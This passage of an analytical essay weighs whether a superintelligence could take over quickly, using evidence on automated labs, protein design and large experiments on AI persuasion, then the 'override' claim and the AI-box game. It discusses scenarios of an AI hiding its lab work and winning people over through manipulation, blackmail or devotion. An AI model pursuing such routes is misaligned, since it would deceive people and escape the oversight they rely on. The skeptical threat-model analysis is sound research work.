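At room temperature, an error of 0.1 eV in the barrier changes the predicted rate nearly fifty-fold. In the mechanosynthesis experiments on silicon, the two competing bonds to the carbon differed in energy by only 0.03 eV, so an ordinary calculation could easily have predicted the wrong outcome.

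A superintelligence might find better approximations. In 2025, Microsoft researchers announced Skala, an approximation that a neural network learned from a large set of very accurate calculations. It predicts the energy that holds small molecules together to within about 0.04 eV, although an error of that size in a barrier would still change a reaction's rate about fivefold. A designer can also choose parts in which the right bond is much stronger than the alternatives, so that small errors matter less. Drexler relied on this freedom when he argued that engineers need to understand only the designs they choose, while scientists have to explain whatever they find in nature.

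Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is protein folding. A protein's chain could fold into an astronomical number of shapes, and Yudkowsky recalls in "AGI Ruin" that critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict which one it would take. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system built by Google's DeepMind, did so for most proteins in a blind test, often about as accurately as a laboratory measurement. It had found regularities that let it predict the shape directly, without searching through the possible shapes or simulating the folding step by step, one of which the critics had assumed would be necessary.

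AlphaFold's success is a good reason to doubt anyone who calls a calculation impossible because the obvious method would take too long. But AlphaFold could replace future experiments because it had learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, often spending months or years on a single one. It also predicts a protein's resting shape, and designing a machine that moves, takes instructions and builds things requires knowing much more than that.

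Differences between real samples and simulated ones also cause difficulties, and no real sample matches the calculation. A simulation of silicon usually describes a perfect crystal, whereas laboratory silicon has impurities, surface damage and other effects of its past treatment. Surface problems ended the Nottingham group's attempt to build on diamond. A superintelligence could guess that such problems would occur, but it would have to examine a particular sample to know what was wrong with it.

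### Thinking time and bench time

A useful question here is how much extra intelligence would add if everything else stayed the same. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence" in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Economists ask the same question about labour and land. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei's list of things that could limit a very intelligent AI includes the speed at which cells grow and equipment runs, missing data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics.

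He nevertheless expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten. He argues that a few discoveries account for much of the progress in biology, and that researchers could often have made them earlier. For instance, biologists first noticed the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. He also thinks that AI would gradually find ways round the other limits, for example by inventing faster experiments.

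Such estimates depend on how much of the work is experimental and how many experiments better thinking could make unnecessary. Suppose a project would take people 20 years, with 90% of that time spent thinking and 10% at the laboratory bench. A superintelligence that did all the thinking instantly would finish in two years, or in about ten weeks if its better thinking also made nine tenths of the experiments unnecessary. If people would instead spend half of the 20 years at the bench, the superintelligence would need ten years, or one year with nine tenths of the experiments removed.

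In general, if *b* is the share of a *T*-year project that people would spend at the bench, *s* is how many times faster the new mind thinks, and *r* is the share of the experiments it still has to do, the project takes

T × [(1 − b) / s + b × r]

years. Once *s* is very large, the first term almost vanishes and thinking even faster makes no difference. The table gives the results for a 20-year project with instant thinking.

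| Share of the work done at the bench | All experiments still needed | Half still needed | One tenth still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 1 year | about 10 weeks |
| 50% | 10 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 90% | 18 years | 9 years | about 22 months |

The results range from ten weeks to 18 years, although every cell assumes the same infinitely fast mind. The difference comes entirely from the share of the work that happens at the bench and the share of experiments that better thinking can remove. Amodei's tenfold speed-up matches the top left cell, but many other combinations of the two shares would give the same figure.

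Kaj Sotala's 2017 paper "How feasible is the rapid development of artificial superintelligence?" is mostly relevant to the second fraction. Drawing on research into human experts, Sotala divides expertise into recognising patterns and mentally simulating what will happen next. He argues that an AI could do much better than people at both, despite real limits to prediction. A chemist who could simulate reactions reliably would need to test only the most promising ones. But human experts learn to recognise patterns by getting feedback, and a simulation's accuracy depends on the data behind it. Sotala's argument is therefore strongest in fields where someone has already collected plenty of data.

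The formula leaves out the speed of the experiments. A robotic laboratory can run hundreds at once, which shortens the lab work even without better thinking. It helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If a project needs 24 successive rounds of testing and each round takes a month, it will take two years however many robots there are.

### A proof in 88 hours

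Mathematics needs almost no laboratory time, because a computer can check a formal proof as soon as it is written. In September 2026 OpenAI directed about 10,000 AI agents at the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The problem asks whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down and produce infinite speeds, and the agents proved that this can happen. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that the question had been open for roughly 90 years.

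The agents found the proof in about 88 hours. Their combined working time was about a century. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations.

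Mathematicians dispute how much of the credit belongs to OpenAI. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI. OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster suspects that his work with OpenAI's tools may have helped the agents, but OpenAI denies having seen it. Even if the agents got a hint, they finished a very hard proof in four days.

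The first term of the formula can evidently become very small for some problems. The second term did not apply here because there were no experiments to wait for.

### AI at the laboratory bench

In one AI project from October 2026, thinking time can be separated fairly well from bench work. Google and the Polish start-up Molecule.one combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, a chemistry system that directs a robotic laboratory. They wanted a new reaction that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins two common building blocks for drugs. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, the AI had an idea and a detailed plan within three days. RBC-Ukraine's *AI brings "alien science" closer* reports that the project began on 2 October and that on 12 October the system took 30 minutes to specify 384 experiments, which chemists then checked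 and adjusted.

Almost all of the 384 experiments failed. Chemists found that two ingredients present in nearly every experiment were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment that left out one of the two had worked, so they based a new round on it. In that round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, with all the steps in one container, 6 of 7 did. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked on a wide range of starting materials. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* puts the total time at 31 days.

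Even if the AI had spent all of the first ten days thinking, doing that thinking instantly would still have left a project of about three weeks. Better thinking might have saved more time. The 384 spoiled experiments made up nearly four fifths of those in the three rounds, and a chemist who had foreseen the incompatibility could have skipped almost all of them. We can't tell from this one case whether a superintelligence would have foreseen it. The information may have been in the literature, or nobody may ever have mixed those two ingredients before.

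Maria's earlier collaboration with OpenAI shows how much automation can shorten lab work. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the company's GPT-5.4 model proposed an additive for a reaction that drug chemists use but find unreliable. Maria ran 10,080 reactions. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that the average yield (the share of the possible product that a reaction makes) rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and that 11 of 14 reactions improved when chemists repeated them by hand on a larger scale. XYZ's *Polish start-up boasts of a breakthrough in using AI in science* reports that the work took three months. A chemist doing three reactions a day would have needed more than nine years.

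Some materials can be tested even faster. An automated laboratory called PoLARIS made and measured 120 samples of light-emitting nanocrystals in 12 hours, using each result to choose the next recipe. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When the laboratory chooses its next experiment*, which describes the work, also reports that AI systems now propose new materials faster than laboratories can test them. The chemist Zhiling Zheng, quoted in WashU's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (2026), says AI is already good at predicting new structures, but most laboratory chemists care more about making them. In Zheng's own project, AI narrowed about 4,000 possible changes to a family of porous crystals to ten promising materials for collecting water from air. The ten stood out in simulations, and someone still has to work out how to make such materials.

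Automated laboratories can also make mistakes quickly. In 2023 researchers reported that an AI-guided laboratory had made more than 40 new materials. Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?* reports that within months critics had found what they called "systematic errors all the way through", in both the calculations and the experiments. If the critics were right, automation had sped up the chemistry, but people still had to identify the materials it produced.

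Setting up the equipment also takes time. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a robot lets researchers do 5 to 10 times as many experiments as they could by hand, but scientists and engineers can spend weeks preparing it for a new experiment, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*. The laboratory built an AI system, AutoLabs, to write the robot's instructions. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the robot could fully carry out only two of the five experiments in a test.

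Protein design gives the best support for the idea that thinking can replace experiments. Biologists often want a new protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. In 2022 a leading method still required them to test tens of thousands of designs for each target, and usually fewer than 1% worked. In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues reported that 19% of the designs from their AI system, RFdiffusion, stuck to their targets. A 2025 paper on another system, BindCraft, reported an average of about 46%. Raising the success rate from 1% to 46% cuts the number of tests needed per working design by about 98%, compared with 90% in the worked example.

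The remaining tests take time, because someone has to order the DNA, grow the protein in cells and measure whether it sticks. In 2025 the start-up Chai Discovery designed antibodies for 52 targets and tested at most 20 designs for each. For half of the targets, at least one design stuck, and the whole process took just under two weeks. That is very fast for biology, but a project that needed 50 such rounds in sequence would take nearly two years. Sticking to a target is also one of the simplest things a protein can do.

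### Checkable and open-ended problems

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead distinguish between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended tasks, and see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on the two. They also expect human institutions to set the pace at which AI changes society. For instance, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They think reform could shorten the trials. They say AI executives who forecast a century of progress in a few years often ignore such bottlenecks, and link to Amodei's essay as an example, although he discusses bottlenecks at length.

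Their evidence for the chasm includes an experiment on AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model credit and extra computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the credit unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to their findings.

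These agents needed only computers, so slow laboratory work cannot explain their failure. They lacked the judgement to choose a good approach and drop a bad one, and developing nanotechnology would also require that judgement. Researchers can check whether a finished molecular machine works, but deciding which of many possible routes to pursue is an open-ended problem. An earlier finding also suggests caution in judging untested ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the advantage disappeared once experts had carried out both sets.

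Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. AI companies have also released stronger models since. More importantly, a superintelligence would by definition be better than the best humans at open-ended research too, so the gap is a reason to expect superintelligence later, but it does not limit what one could do once it arrived. A superintelligence would still have to wait, as people do, for cells to grow or a microscope to cool.

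### The first machines would be the slowest

Yudkowsky's scenario begins with proteins, the part of nanotechnology where AI can already replace the most experiments. Protein designers had a huge stock of measured structures to learn from. For mechanosynthesis, researchers have published only some hundreds of attempts at a handful of reactions, so a superintelligence would have to start by collecting data or calculate how reactions will turn out much more accurately than anyone can now.

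To finish within weeks, it would also need nearly everything to work the first time. If a design relies on five new kinds of part, and each has an even chance of working at the first attempt, the chance that all five work is only about 3%. A superintelligence could improve those odds by including spares and choosing designs that tolerate faults, but each failure would still require another round of lab work. The record in chemistry and biology suggests that it could do in a few years what might take people many decades, but nothing in that record supports a timeline of a few weeks for a kind of machinery that nobody has built before.

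Once the first tiny machines worked, they could speed up progress by building and testing others, turning months of bench work into hours. This happens at the end of *That Alien Message*, when the trapped civilisation can at last work "at a reasonable speed". Most of the delay would come early, while the superintelligence still depended on human laboratories. It could shorten this stage by running thousands of experiments at once, but that would take so many robots, suppliers and so much money that people would probably notice. A project that stayed hidden by using only a few mail-order laboratories would be slower.

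## How persuasive are AI systems today?

An AI that needed human laboratories would also need people to agree to help it. Nobody can yet measure how well a superintelligence would persuade them, but researchers have tested current language models on tens of thousands of people. In written conversations, the best models now change opinions more than expert human persuaders do, although the average change is modest and most of it fades within months.

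### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of them then talk to an AI that has instructions to argue for the statement. The others, the control group, talk to an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the persuasive effect is

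effect = average final rating of the persuaded group − average final rating of the control group

The control group matters because people's answers drift even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Suppose both groups start with an average of 40, and the persuaded group ends at 54 while the control group ends at 42. Persuasion then accounts for 12 of the persuaded group's 14-percentage-point rise.

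An average change of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that one person in eight moved by nearly 100 and the rest did not move. Some researchers instead count how many people support the policy, so a 12-point change means 12 more supporters per hundred people. The two measures are not comparable, because someone who moves from 45 to 55 adds only ten points on the first but counts as a whole new supporter on the second.

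A rating taken straight after a conversation also doesn't show whether the change will last or whether the person will act on it. To find out, researchers have to contact people again months later, or give them a chance to act, such as by donating money.

### The study in *Science*

Early experiments gave little sign that AI was unusually persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports a spring 2024 experiment with nearly 26,000 Americans, some of whom read a single message of 150 to 250 words written by a person or by one of 24 language models. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank as size increased. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailoring a message to the reader, or letting the reader discuss it with the AI, was not clearly more persuasive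 than a generic message.

In much larger experiments, by contrast, conversations averaging nine minutes were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. *Science* published the results that December.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what made them persuasive.

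| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of an older one thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Persuasion training, on open models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, on commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

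Model size mattered less than what developers did to a model after its initial training. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which companies refine in different and secret ways.

The persuasion training used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how far a person would change their mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations made no significant difference.

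Personalisation did little, although people have worried about it for years. The researchers gave some models the participant's own explanation of their views, and others their age, gender and party as well. No method added as much as one point. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI and helped run the study, emphasises this finding in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*

A model instructed to present facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values, which political psychologists recommend, worked worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and draws out the other person's experiences. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

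Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model trying to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker material.

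Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective settings and estimated that an AI built for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Elections may be harder to influence than opinions on single policies. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes a study in *Nature*. Chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. About one person in ten in those two countries, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote, but the researchers did not observe actual votes.

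### Against debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

None of these results shows whether a skilled person would have done better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals with either a person or one of several leading models. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to.

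The researchers worked hard to find strong human opponents for the AI. They held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues everyone would argue about, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers won prizes of up to £1,000.

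| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Nearly nine years of competition on average, and eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

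AI was clearly more persuasive than every group of people, and on all ten issues. The most persuasive individual, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in the same experiments. Because most people held only ten or twenty conversations, the researchers adjusted each person's estimate towards their group's average, which can hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Even without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16.

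The researchers then tried to help the humans catch up by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching raised their effect by about one point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them, measured against its performance in the same experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

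### Speed and information

Limiting the AI's speed and message length reduced its lead much more than coaching the human debaters did. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In a further test, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

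This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from writing more in the same conversation, not from understanding people better or arguing more cleverly. Most of the extra text seems to have been information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only about half as much. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect.

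That figure probably makes the explanation look tidier than it is. Averages vary much less randomly than individual conversations do, and the researchers did not assign claims at random. They also limited length and speed together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. By the paper's figures, the debaters made about three checkable claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters but only tied with them. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something besides facts also affected the results.

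The rules of the experiment also favoured a fast writer. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people pasting in text from a chatbot, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could prepare good answers in advance and send them in seconds. Prepared answers would not make up for all of the AI's speed, but with them the humans might have lost by less.

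Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that appeals to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

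### Getting people to act

For an AI that needed human helpers, changing people's behaviour would matter more than changing their opinions. The fourth experiment compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI.

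The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, though the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The estimated gap of 14.7 pence is more precise, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Canvassers normally work face to face and ask for far more than a pound, so the experiment may not have tested them at what they do best.

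Talking to an AI can also lead people to sign real petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Signing counted only if participants went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

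The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. Neither found a significant correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it. The experiments could have missed a real but weak link, because they compared few conditions and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced. Still, instructions to give information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points to the signing rate. Instructions that let the AI mix all the strategies, such as stirring emotions or helping people plan what they would do, added 23.7 points.

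The difference may arise because changing minds and prompting action are separate tasks. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. The AI seems to have been good at getting sympathetic people to do something easy, which is useful to a campaign but far from making them act against their own wishes.

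### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, about 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The contest with human experts had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers gave people from it a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of the bonus people donated.

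A change that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, so the small effect that remained is evidence of real persuasion. But anyone who wanted lasting influence would probably have to keep having these conversations. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### Why earlier averages found no advantage

A reader who looked only at summaries of the research would have reached a different conclusion. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found language models and humans about equally persuasive. To compare studies that used different scales, they calculated a standardised difference called Hedges' g, which is roughly

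g = (average for AI − average for humans) / standard deviation

The combined result was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, which is plausible, even the top of that interval is an advantage of only about 2 points, compared with 5 to 8 points in the later contest.

The seven studies were older, and the search for them ended in May 2025. Of the 12 comparisons drawn from them, five involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already outdated by then, and seven tested a single written message with no conversation. A person writing one message can take as long as necessary and make it as long as the AI's. This removes the speed advantage that seems to have decided the later contest, so one would expect an average of roughly zero.

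The results of the seven studies also varied far more than chance would explain. The paper tried to account for this by analysing the AI model, the format and the topic together. In that analysis, conversation was much more persuasive than single messages. But the analysis estimated five effects from 12 data points, and it also made GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4. The paper warns against relying on it.

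Newer models have also become more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments in August and November 2025. They measured the share of people who supported each policy rather than average ratings. In the first experiment, a conversation with an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a person making the case. On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the video. The researchers based that estimate on an earlier study because a technical fault had left the video blank.

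An earlier study in a very similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Better models probably explain part of the change. But the comparison is less direct than a contest between two people typing, because the video lasted a minute at most and could not answer questions, while the AI wrote more than 600 words in a typical conversation.

Chen and colleagues also compared the fact-heavy instructions from the *Science* study with a plain request to persuade. The two worked equally well overall, which casts doubt on the idea that facts are what persuade people. The fact-heavy version seemed to help Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok slightly, by amounts that could be chance, but it clearly made OpenAI's models less persuasive. GPT-4.1's effect dropped from 17.1 points to 12.7, and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

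In an analysis of 4,790 of the conversations, citing sources and numbers had almost no connection with how far people were persuaded, while urging them to do something, such as calling their representative, had the strongest connection. Such appeals may not have caused the persuasion, since an AI may make them mainly to people who already seem to be coming round. But the result is a reason not to assume that more facts always make an AI more persuasive. In the contest over policy opinions, every AI was instructed to rely heavily on facts, so that experiment could not show whether another approach would have worked better.

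### Outside the experiment

Almost all of this evidence comes from short written conversations with paid research participants, most of whom had little at stake. The researchers paid for their attention, but getting people's attention may be the hardest part of persuasion elsewhere. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 for each voter won over, including the cost of reaching people, which is a useful but not dramatic saving on the $100 for traditional campaigning.

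Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, there should be signs by now, and finds none. This is some evidence that the results do not carry over well to real-world use. The evidence is weaker because nobody can reliably recognise AI persuasion, and a successful influence campaign might look like an ordinary change in public opinion.

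Conversations with strangers also leave out much of how people influence each other. A friend, a doctor or an experienced negotiator might be more persuasive than a canvasser typing to a stranger. Speaking face to face could help humans too, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies that found only a small benefit from video.

People are also harder to persuade when they distrust the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling them beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, so warnings are easy to give but this one left most of the effect in place. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that showing participants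 a general warning before an AI tried to change their views gave them some protection.

Beating human experts is also a limited standard, because human experts do not control the people they talk to. The experiments covered ordinary issues on which many people hold their opinions loosely, and participants in the fundraising experiment could give away at most a pound. None of the experiments tested whether an AI could persuade someone to betray an employer or ignore an obvious danger, or what a superintelligence might be able to do. Even on everyday policies, only 48% of the participants who initially opposed the proposal and talked to the AI supported it by the end of the conversation, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders.

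## Could words or images take control of a person?

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to treat people as "manipulable machinery", which goes far beyond persuading them to support a policy or give a few pence to charity. Many degrees of influence lie between the two, and people who disagree about superpersuasion often have different ones in mind.

### From argument to override

| Level | What the persuader can do | Has anyone done it? |
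|---|---|---|
| Argument | Change a loosely held opinion in one conversation | Yes, both people and current AI systems |
| Devotion | Over weeks or months, change the beliefs and loyalties of someone who wants to keep listening | Yes, for example cult leaders and some politicians |
| Mass devotion | Do the same to huge numbers of people at once, adapting to each of them | Partly: religions and political movements do it, with much less adaptation |
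| Override | Make nearly anyone, including people determined to resist, act against their firmest commitments | Not by communication alone |
| Puppetry | Produce any chosen action with the right noise or picture | No |

Few people argue for puppetry, and Yudkowsky's claim is about override. In 2002 he defended what he called the "very strong" claim that a mind beyond the human range could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

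The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way". He can't have checked every combination, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 20,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴³, strings of ten. His confidence must come from a general view of what words can do to a listener.

Ten words can have drastic effects. A parent who hears "your house is on fire and your children are inside" may run in and die. But that message works through what the parent cares about most, and wouldn't work on someone without children. Caplan is probably right that ten words can't defeat a person's strongest wishes. His example doesn't rule out a long conversation, or a lie that turns those wishes to another end. Hypnosis is a weak counterexample to his view, because it works mainly on willing and suggestible people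 and doesn't seem to make them do things they strongly object to.

Some sceptics who share Caplan's instinct still think an AI might match the most charismatic leaders in history, and do so with many people at once, but they would be surprised by anything stronger. One of their reasons is that persuaders usually have something to offer, such as an employer's salary or a friend's company, whereas a confined AI has only its words. They also doubt that tailoring a message to each individual adds much once a persuader has a version for each of a hundred or so types of listener. This doubt has support, though only for short conversations, from the experiments in which personal information barely helped AI persuaders.

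Part of the disagreement is about what "superpersuasion" means. To many people it suggests that the AI talks normally and the listener mysteriously agrees. Others also use it to cover blackmail, bribery and deception. An AI with money or secrets could get a good deal of cooperation by those means, as criminals do, without unusual skill at persuasion.

### Would ordinary political talent be enough?

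Another group thinks an AI could take power by winning people's devotion, so it doesn't matter whether it could override their minds. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon could not control anyone's neurons, but each came to command a state that built weapons and factories on his orders. An AI with similar talent could back many ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and put more effort into those who made progress. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did for years before the First World War gave him his chance.

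The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look. War, revolution or economic collapse had already destabilised the countries these men took over, so their success may owe as much to circumstances as to their skill. Nobody has counted the equally ambitious people who failed, so we can't tell how often such talent succeeds. These leaders also had money, newspapers and armed supporters. Defenders of the argument reply that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which would be a strange coincidence if luck explained everything.

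An AI might also be more persuasive than any single leader by combining the talents of many. Each great persuader appeals to some people and repels others, so a system that could imitate all of them might win over most people. But a persuader's age, face and reputation are part of the appeal, and an AI could not always copy those. Humans may also be closer to the limit of what is possible in persuasion than in mathematics, because our ancestors benefited for a very long time from persuading each other and resisting persuasion, but not from proving theorems. That is a reason to expect AI to have a smaller lead in persuasion, although evolution prepared people to resist other humans rather than something that never tires and can talk to millions at once.

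The political argument shows that an AI could be dangerous without taking control of anyone's mind. But building a movement takes years and happens largely in public, so the argument does little to support the claim that an AI could take over quickly and unnoticed.

### A brain without guarantees

In the last round of Yudkowsky's quiz, Soberskeptic says that people are "an ornery lot" and can always refuse. Oldhand answers that this treats the conversation as a contest of wills. In Oldhand's view, a superintelligence would work like a security expert, searching the brain's parts for a route from something the person hears to something the person does, whether or not that route included a good argument.

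Security engineers sometimes prove that a program has a particular property, such as never writing to a protected area of memory. Oldhand suggests some equivalents for a person: never accepting an invalid argument, never getting into a self-destructive state, and never passing on a false idea that other people also fall for. No human meets these conditions. Even stubbornness could help an attacker, because someone who feels sure that words can't harm them may conclude it is safe to keep listening.

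Oldhand is right that brains come without guarantees, but this shows only that they can fail. Soberskeptic has the best reply. He accepts that some secret series of words might sway a particular person, but doubts that even a superintelligence could work it out from that person's social media profile.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment, the role-play mentioned at the end of his quiz, for people who said they would never let a confined AI out. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they exchange text messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player may not offer real bribes, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI. The players may reveal only the result unless both agree to reveal more.

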